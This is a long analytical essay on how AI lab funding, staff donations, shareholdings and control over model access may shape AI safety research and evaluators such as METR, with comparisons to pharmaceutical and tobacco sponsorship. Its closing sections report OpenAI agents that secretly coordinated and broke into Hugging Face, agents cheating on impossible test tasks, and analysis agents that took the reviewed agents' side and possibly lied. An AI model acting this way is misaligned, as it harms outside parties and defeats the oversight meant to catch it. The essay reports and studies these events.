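Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also tried adding a funder to their model that picked scientists at random. The community then had to be more diverse before the sponsor could mislead it. They consider a lottery more practical than ignoring sponsored work, because a funder often can't tell which work a company paid for, but they suggest more modelling before anyone relies on the idea. Real schemes usually hold the lottery among proposals that have passed a quality check.

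### Growth without persuasion

A simpler, invented example shows how a group can grow without its members changing their beliefs. Suppose 50 researchers study questions useful to labs and 50 study other questions. The first group gets more jobs, computing power and mentoring, so it grows by 20 percent each cycle, while the second stays the same size.

| Cycle | Questions useful to labs | Other questions | Share useful to labs |
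|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 | 124 | 50 | 71% |
| 10 | 310 | 50 | 86% |

None of the researchers changed their mind, so if they were surveyed about whether a lab had influenced their choice of topic, all of them could truthfully answer no.

In general, if the groups multiply by *g* and *h* each cycle, the ratio of their sizes multiplies by *g/h*. After *t* cycles, the share of a group that began at share *s* is

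*s gᵗ / (s gᵗ + (1 − s) hᵗ)*.

The lab-friendly share changes only because the two groups grow at different rates. If the number of researchers on other questions also grew, by 10 percent a cycle, the share after ten cycles would be 70 percent instead of 86.

In the example, 50 people still study the neglected questions and the field as a whole has more than tripled, so those questions have not necessarily lost anything. Holman and Bruner's model has a community of fixed size, so every newcomer who learns a sponsored method takes a place that someone with another method might have had. Which of the two AI safety resembles more depends on what the 260 additional researchers would have done otherwise. If they would have written ordinary software, the other 50 have only become less visible, but if they would have studied the neglected questions, those questions have lost many potential researchers.

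### Medicine and tobacco

The best evidence that sponsorship affects findings comes from medicine, where researchers usually disclose who funded a trial. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review of 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with others. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

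| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product appeared effective | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agreed with results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this result as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could have made favourable results either much more or much less common.

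The sponsored studies looked no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Their one clear weakness was that their conclusions matched their results less often.

Industrial selection would produce competent studies that lean towards the sponsor. But a company could get the same pattern by testing only drugs it already expected to work, by comparing them with a badly chosen dose of a rival drug, or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

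*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs under different sponsors, which ruled out the possibility that sponsors simply had better drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Unpublished trials were an important part of the explanation, and Oostrom thought that making companies register trials in advance might help. Registration makes it harder for a company to hide a trial, but it would do little about industrial selection, because the company can still give all its money to researchers like Morganroth.

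Favourable trials also get much of the attention. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 highly cited trials funded by industry alone (92 percent), and in 85 of 106 funded partly by industry (80 percent). This doesn't show that the sponsors biased the trials, since readers may cite successful treatments more, but a doctor who reads only highly cited industry-funded trials will still see mostly results that favour the sponsor.

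Sponsors don't always gain from flattering results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of whether statins, a class of heart drug, prevent clogged arteries. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller benefits. Their conclusions were still favourable more often, in 18 of 19 studies compared with 21 of 28 others, though a difference that size could be chance. One plausible explanation for the smaller benefits is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so inflated results would lose it a lot of money.

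In their 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Tobacco companies also promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto add that they funded work on genetic causes. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so that research could be entirely sound, but it still helped the companies by drawing attention away from cigarettes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial distraction, and give Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and obesity as another example.

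Distraction is closer to what people fear in AI safety than the heart-drug case. The heart-drug companies needed cardiologists to believe something false, but a sponsor can distract a field just by having researchers study something else, even if everything they find is true.

### Technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla illustrated their comparison between technology and tobacco companies with an imaginary health conference in 2019. More than 10,000 researchers discuss the harm tobacco does, among other topics, while tobacco companies pay for much of the conference and fund many of the speakers. The imaginary conference represented that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Abdalla and Abdalla also found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point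 taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

That finding shows how many academics have been exposed to the companies' money, but not how it affected them. It includes people who took only one award, and it doesn't compare what they worked on before and after. If most of a profession has ties, it is also hard to find enough people without them for a fair comparison.

Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with policy, argue that if governments wait for strong evidence before regulating AI, they give an advantage to whoever shapes the evidence, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. One of their examples is an article by seventeen researchers that called for policy based on science and evidence. Five of the seventeen, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Casper and colleagues therefore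 want the first regulations to make companies produce information about risks. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety, but it can't replace evidence of a particular danger, because someone could use it to explain away the lack of evidence for almost anything.

The best data on industry ties in technology research concern social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rules. They found such ties for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent of the 295 mentioned one. Of the 227 articles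 that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties.

An article counted as having a tie if even one author had one, so a small group could account for many articles, and only 21 percent of authors had any ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years each author had received funding from or collaborated with each company, and found that the top tenth of authors had 79 percent of the total. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had ties. About a third of the academic editors also had ties, and editors who handled more social media papers were more likely to have them. Industrial selection would look roughly like this, with companies giving long-term support to a few people who become prominent and then judge others' work.

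Industry ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Articles on sharing misinformation averaged half as many citations as those on platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics received similar total citations. A topic can become prominent because many people work on it, even if other scientists find each paper less useful.

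The study cannot show whether companies picked people who already studied users' behaviour or people turned to it after companies supported them. Another possibility is that companies seek out scientists who are already famous. Public records are also incomplete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public sources showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

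Sponsors can also affect findings through choices that each look reasonable. In their earlier paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards of statistical significance in studies involving Meta. In a company study of users' well-being, a benefit counted as significant at *p* < 0.1. A collaboration with academics on the 2020 election found that people who left the platform were 2.6 percent less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with *p* = 0.015. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, the *p*-value rose to 0.076 and they treated the effect as not significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but the corrected result would still have counted as significant under the looser standard used for the well-being benefit.

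### How much carries over to AI safety

Holman and Bruner's mechanism requires scientists who use different methods, a field that rewards productivity, and a sponsor that can choose whom to help. AI safety has all three. The 93 safety and ethics researchers who answered the survey in *Studying People to Study AI* agreed that studies of human subjects were valuable but disagreed about which studies produce valid evidence, and technical researchers valued them less than others did. Researchers who publish well-received work get better jobs and more students. Labs choose whom to hire, whom to accept as fellows and whom to give early access to a model, and lab staff who donate their earnings choose whom to fund.

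Philanthropists could unintentionally make this worse by funding the people with the best publication records. If some of those records are good because a lab provided computing power and well-known co-authors, the philanthropists are in the same position as the independent funder that counted sponsored trials. They would do better to judge each applicant by what she achieved with the resources she had.

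The analogy with drug companies is weaker when it comes to the sponsor's motives. A drug company wants research to show that its drug works, whereas AI labs sometimes publish alarming findings about their own models. This counts against the idea that labs favour researchers who find their products safe.

However, a lab may welcome some alarming findings and have no use for others. If a researcher finds that a model deceives its users and that better training reduces the problem, the lab has something to fix and perhaps a better product as a result. If she finds that nobody can make the next generation of models safe in time, the lab has a reason to stop building them. Labs could therefore select for research on problems they can fix, rather than research that makes them look good. Researchers who specialise in such problems would become more common, and their findings could all be both correct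 and alarming.

Labs also use safety research themselves, as the statin makers used their animal studies. If a lab relies on a tool to detect deception and the tool doesn't work, the lab may release a model that embarrasses it or does serious damage. Google DeepMind had good reason to find out whether sparse autoencoders worked, and it published its finding that they performed poorly. Labs' influence could make the field more accurate on questions like this. The incentive is worse when the true answer would hurt a lab more than the false one, as it might if the question is whether a profitable model is too dangerous to sell.

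Many lab researchers joined because they feared what AI might do, but their sincerity isn't enough to protect the field. The scientists in Holman and Bruner's model want only the truth, and the sponsor misleads them anyway. People who fear AI can also hold very different views about what to do. Someone who thinks the labs should close is less likely to apply for a job at one than someone equally frightened who hopes to make the labs' AI systems safer. A lab's safety team can therefore be sincere and still be a poor sample of the people who worry about AI.

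Lab researchers who fear catastrophe may choose fellows who share that concern, even if the company would earn more from people who improve its products. Selection would then favour safety over profit, at least within the range of projects the company tolerates. The model assumes a sponsor with one goal, but a lab whose staff and shareholders want different things could push the field towards either safety or profit.

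A closer parallel is in how researchers measure success. Arrhythmia suppression spread partly because it was quick and cheap to measure. In AI safety, running a standard test costs much less than finding out how a far more capable system would behave in the world. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and others that found many tests meant to measure safety mostly reflected a model's general ability. A lab whose models score better each year has reason to like such tests, but so does any researcher in a hurry. Their popularity alone therefore isn't evidence of industrial selection.

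Cardiologists could eventually settle their argument by counting deaths in a randomised trial. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has not happened, so a mistaken method could stay in use longer in AI safety than it did in medicine.

The mechanism therefore applies best to labs as an account of how they can change which questions get the most researchers. To do this, they only need to help some researchers expand their work faster than others. This can happen even if the labs don't want false results and every researcher is sincere. The claim that labs select for false conclusions needs more evidence, and is most plausible on questions where the truth would harm the labs.

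Researchers could test for selection by recording what newcomers think and work on before they have any contact with a lab, then following them for several years. If people the labs help keep their original views but come to publish and mentor much more than similar people without that help, selection is changing the field. If their views move towards the labs', the cause is something else, such as persuasion or a wish to fit in. Holman and Bruner made a rough version of this comparison for one cardiologist, using papers eight years apart. The AI safety field has about a thousand people, which is few enough to include everyone.

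## Money from AGI labs, their staff and their shareholders

Money from AGI labs reaches outside safety researchers through grants from the labs, personal donations from their employees, and grants from foundations that own shares in them. These three sources differ in who chooses the recipients and in what those people would lose if a recipient published an unwelcome finding, though people often call all of it lab money.

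| Source of the money | Who chooses the recipient | What the giver could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Company staff, or a panel they appoint | Sales, reputation and freedom from regulation |
| Its employees | Each donor, or an adviser the donor trusts | The value of their remaining shares, and perhaps good relations at work |
| A foundation with shares in the lab | The foundation's trustees and grantmakers | Money for future grants |

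Suppose an evaluator finds a danger so serious that a lab's shares fall by 10 percent. An employee with $5 million in shares loses $500,000. A foundation with $1 billion in shares has $100 million less to give away, but its staff don't become poorer. They may still mind a great deal if they think their grants save lives, so a donor can have a conflict of interest without benefiting personally from the lab's success. Selling the shares removes most of the conflict.

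### What labs pay for directly

Labs' grants to outside safety research have been fairly small. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They and several philanthropists promised it more than $10 million. At the end of that year, OpenAI offered $10 million, with help from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for work on aligning superhuman systems. Anthropic has since announced a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing.

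Labs also contribute to government programmes. The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million and backers that included Anthropic, and OpenAI added $7.5 million in early 2026. A lab that pays into such a programme has less say over who gets the money than if it ran its own, though it can stop contributing if it dislikes the results.

The dollar sums come to a little over $30 million across about three years, some of it from philanthropists. This isn't a total, because labs have made other grants. But one non-profit, FAR.AI, secured about as much in 2025 alone, from supporters including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

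Anthropic may soon give far more. In October 2026 it proposed putting 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, as Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached a month later. The board could add another 2 percent of the company's shares each time its value rose by half above a set baseline. Anthropic has suggested that the fund might support non-profits, help workers affected by AI, or give money directly to groups of people. It has not said how much, if any, would go to safety research, but a thousandth of the fund would be about $75 million. Anthropic would wholly own the fund, so the fund's grants would be lab grants unless the company gave outsiders control of them.

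A lab can also commission a particular piece of work. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 percent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

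Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders at the time, explained on LessWrong in January 2025 that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

Epoch then published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. If an OpenAI model did much worse on those problems than on the others, that would be a reason to suspect it had trained on the others. Epoch also received $70,000 for the benchmark from Coefficient Giving in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

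In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10 percent. This wasn't directly comparable with OpenAI's own score, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power. Still, Epoch published a lower score that OpenAI can't have welcomed, which suggests that OpenAI's money did not capture Epoch. The harm came from the secrecy, which kept mathematicians from deciding whether they wanted to help OpenAI and readers from knowing who had paid for the test.

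### The wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff

Employees' donations could soon be much larger than labs' grants. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which made the pledge worth $112 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

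Most of this money is still in Anthropic shares. The founders sold just over 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* put the founders' combined stake at about $150 billion. If a regulator halved the company's value, the founders' charities would lose about $56 billion. Even a founder who cares only about those charities would have a financial reason to oppose the regulator.

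Other employees have money to give. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion in shares. About half of its employees take part in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Staff pledges, company matches and the new public benefit fund could together provide $156 billion, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported by Inquisitr.

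Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects effective altruism to shape where much of the money goes. Effective altruists try to find the causes where donations do the most good, and many count advanced AI among them. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Busy donors may leave the details to Coefficient Giving or smaller advisers such as Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation.

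Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety research. Effective altruists also give to malaria prevention and animal welfare, and some Anthropic staff have donated to politicians. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. This suggests that not everyone at Anthropic wants to avoid regulation, though a company can support some rules and oppose others that would cost it more.

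The donations may also be slow to arrive. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, is more optimistic and estimates that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

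Karnofsky led work on the 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. The revised policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that this is difficult, because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing.

### Could donors capture the organisations that oversee Anthropic?

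A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2026 that donations from AI company staff could capture the organisations that are supposed to oversee those companies. Effective altruists encouraged people who worried about AI to work on it, some of them joined AI companies and became rich, and their donations may soon support these organisations. The writer considered an organisation captured once its funding weakened its ability to produce findings that threatened its donors' interests, even if it had no such findings to publish yet.

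This would be industrial selection with thousands of employees as the sponsor. They would give to groups whose evaluations fit into Anthropic's safety policy and pass over groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. The writer conceded that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another and that some might fund its critics, but thought that capture required only enough agreement to shape their combined giving. Employees have colleagues, friends and advisers in common, and an interest in the same share price. A commenter added that Anthropic's hiring already selects for people who agree.

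Effective altruists might struggle to notice this kind of mistake, because they have to ask experts which safety research is good, and many of those experts work at labs or at organisations with the same donors.

The writer thought money from other sources might prevent the problem. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, including Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have started to fund work on AI. Grantmakers might also have conflict-of-interest rules that block much of the influence, though the writer didn't know what rules they had.

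The hard part is telling capture from a community that funds what it believes in, because the same organisations might get the same grants in both cases. One practical check is how long an organisation could survive if it offended the donors in question. Suppose it spends *C* a year, gets a fraction *f* of that from those donors, and has reserves of *R*. If they all left, its reserves would cover the gap for

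*R / (fC)* years.

An evaluator that spends $20 million a year and gets half of it from such donors would have three years to replace them if it had $30 million in reserve. With $2.5 million in reserve, it would have three months, and its director would need unusual courage to publish something the donors hated.

If the argument is right, the writer expected to see three things within five years:

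1. Money from Anthropic shares makes up more than about 40 percent of funding for AI safety non-profits.
2. Groups that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI grow more slowly than the average.
3. METR's budget grows more slowly than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR secures substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

The writer promised to admit being wrong if safety organisations' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic and if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry.

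The first prediction could come true quickly. The field has roughly 1,000 safety workers outside the labs. If they cost $250,000 each, a figure chosen only for illustration, that is $250 million a year. Suppose none of that money comes from Anthropic shares today, and donors then add *E* million dollars a year that does. The new money exceeds 40 percent of the total when

*E / (E + 250) > 0.4*,

which means that *E* is more than about 167. That is $167 million a year, or 0.15 percent of the founders' pledge.

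But a large share of the funding wouldn't prove capture, because the recipients might have big reserves or many donors who disagree with one another. The writer's numbers also overlap. If 45 percent of the money came from Anthropic shares and 55 percent from outside the industry, the first prediction would be right, but half of the condition for admitting error would also be met.

The second prediction is a better test because it concerns which groups donors avoid. MIRI, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, aimed to raise $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser. Donors gave about $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Major new donations then improved MIRI's finances.

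The matching money doesn't fit the theory well. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, so an early investor in Anthropic has helped fund one of its strongest critics. But Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her group. Coefficient Giving might instead doubt that PauseAI's campaigns work. To test the two explanations, someone could compare donors who own Anthropic shares with donors who have similar views but own no shares. If only the shareholders avoided groups like PauseAI, Elmore's explanation would be much more plausible.

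The third prediction is almost impossible to disprove, because METR growing faster than its rivals on money from outside the industry would count as an exception, and METR already refuses money from the industry.

### The dispute over METR

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that labs let independent evaluators work inside them, and named METR as a suitable one, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack writer, attacked METR's independence in a long post on X and called for a Congressional investigation. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access Amodei had proposed, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

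Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. Bass wrote that the foundation held more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares and funded most of the organisations around METR. He argued that METR's backers would fail if Anthropic did, so METR could not risk harming it. He called METR an evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll". He also accused the same donors of paying for frightening journalism about AI, which would increase demand for evaluators.

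The shareholding is real, but Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Coefficient Giving also has a great deal of influence over the field and acknowledged in 2025 that it held a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy. It is trying to rely less on one donor, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and his wife across all its causes, including global health, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

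The size of the stake is less certain. Forbes estimated it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and 0.8 percent of that is $7.7 billion, the figure Bass used. He therefore compared the most the stake could be worth with an earlier estimate of its value, which may exaggerate how fast it grew.

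Good Ventures has a lot to lose if Anthropic's shares fall. Bass also wrote that the shares made up most of its portfolio. The latest tax filing Protos could find listed assets of $10.1 billion. If the foundation's other investments were still worth about that much, a $7.7 billion stake in Anthropic would be 43 percent of the total. At November's valuation the same stake could be worth $12 billion, which would be more than half.

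Berger pointed out that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. There is still a conflict of interest, because Coefficient Giving advises Good Ventures on its grants and would have less money to advise on if the shares lost value.

The link from Good Ventures to METR is much weaker. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model use. It also says it doesn't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. It doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but its list is incomplete, so either may still fund it.

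METR has become stricter about taking money from lab employees. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, once wrote that it was open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they provided less than half its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with on major risk decisions, and was usually stricter in practice.

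In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months. Protos doubled this to get $142 million a year, but donors may have promised the money over several years, and METR may not keep raising money at that rate. The total is still a large increase on 2024, when a grant of about $17 million through a TED initiative was major for METR (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, METR, 2024). If METR can spend the new money freely, it could keep operating after losing a few donors.

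METR's list of supporters contains better evidence of a link to Anthropic's investors than anything in Bass's post. It includes Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The investors Anthropic named when it announced its 2021 round included Tallinn, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences. A donor outside the labs can therefore still own part of one, although Schmidt and Tallinn may have sold their shares since, and METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation.

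Employees' money could also reach METR indirectly. METR accepts grants from the Astralis Foundation and from pooled funds run by Longview, and Transformer expects both organisations to attract donations from Anthropic staff. If an employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers make a grant to METR, the employee hasn't directed the money there. METR can exclude such money only if the fund tells it who the original donors are.

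Bass's conclusion that nobody can trust METR's assessments goes well beyond these facts. If he is right, we should expect METR to be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. Someone could test this by removing the companies' names from METR's reports and asking experts to judge whether each conclusion was as severe as the evidence warranted.

An investor's conflict of interest can also make findings about a competitor harsher. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In 2026 OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A foundation with billions in Anthropic shares might gain if Anthropic's main competitor looked careless. There is no evidence that this affected Redwood's work, but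 the concern is at least as reasonable as the one about METR.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised evaluators more broadly. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, had called on labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found that the group's members had many people and funders in common. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, had been an adviser at OpenAI and had led Longview's AI grantmaking. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Because of these connections, readers should hesitate to count two evaluators who agree as two independent opinions, although the connections don't show that anyone softened a report.

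METR could settle part of the dispute by publishing how much each donor gives. Epoch lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, and the list shows that Coefficient Giving has given Epoch at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. METR's website names many of its donors but not the amounts they gave, so readers can't work out how much of its budget comes from people who own shares in the labs it evaluates.

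## Access to models and freedom to publish

METR can refuse a lab's money, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the lab gives it access. Labs also decide what their own researchers may publish and whom they may talk to. These powers could shape safety research even if nobody outside the labs accepted funding from them.

### What outsiders need from a lab

Anyone can pay to use a released model, and that is enough to answer many questions, such as how often the model gives dangerous advice or how easily users can talk it into breaking its rules. Other questions require something only the lab can provide.

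| What the lab provides | What outsiders can then study |
|---|---|
| Free credits and high usage limits | Rare behaviour that may appear once in thousands of runs |
| A version without safety filters | What the model could do for someone who got round the filters |
| Raw reasoning, the notes a model writes while working | Why a model acted as it did, and whether it tried to hide something |
| Model internals | Which computations inside the network produce a behaviour |
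| Unreleased models and copies saved during training | Dangers before release, and when in training a behaviour appeared |
| Staff and internal documents | How the lab uses its models, and problems outsiders wouldn't think to ask about |

Researchers can study the internals of models that anyone may download, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't release their best models for download. Labs that give researchers generous access can still control what they publish. The labs that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

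Labs mostly give this access voluntarily, so they can decline to give it next time. Suppose an evaluator expects to do *n* more investigations at a lab, each worth *v*. A blunt passage would make its current report better by *b*, but the evaluator thinks the passage raises the chance of losing access by *q*. If the evaluator cares only about the total worth of its work, it will cut the passage when

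*qnv > b*.

With 20 future investigations and a 5 percent risk, *qn* is 1, so the evaluator would cut any passage worth less than an entire investigation. It would do this even if the lab made no threats, because *q* is only the evaluator's guess about how the lab would react. The evaluator would be trying to do as much good as it can, not acting out of greed or timidity. A law or contract that guaranteed access would bring *q* close to zero.

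Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will lose business. A non-profit that charges nothing has the same worry about losing access to models.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a hacking test found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

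METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for this work, but estimated that it used about $400,000 in free credits over six days. It couldn't spend the credits on salaries, so they probably gave it little reason to please OpenAI.

A bigger concern is that METR used them to run agents that did most of the reading, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that their analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and couldn't rule out that some had lied. They also said they could not have finished the investigation in the time they had without AI help.

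OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test had itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. The test had contributed, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way.

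That answer is useful, but it identifies a fault that OpenAI could fix without changing how it trains models. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and three other questions on METR's published list: whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. A reader could therefore believe every sentence of the investigators' report and still underestimate the problem. An innocent explanation is that the original plan allowed for two days, while METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

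OpenAI also chose the data. The investigators couldn't search its systems, and at first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the main message board. OpenAI had supplied the messages too, so the check wasn't fully independent, but it would have caught a lab that handed over only the mildest transcripts.

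OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they noted.

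OpenAI's comments on the draft went beyond confidential details, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they said that METR relies on good relationships with companies and that they knew a report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions.

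This is unusually direct evidence that the power to withdraw access affects what evaluators write. It also shows that evaluators can worry about how other labs will react, because a harsh report about OpenAI might make Google DeepMind less willing to invite anyone. But nobody can tell how large the effect was without comparing the drafts.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* credits the final report with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. An evaluator that can publish a report this damaging isn't captured by the lab, even if the lab influenced the wording.

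### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give evaluators access like an employee's, but they left a lot to negotiate. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

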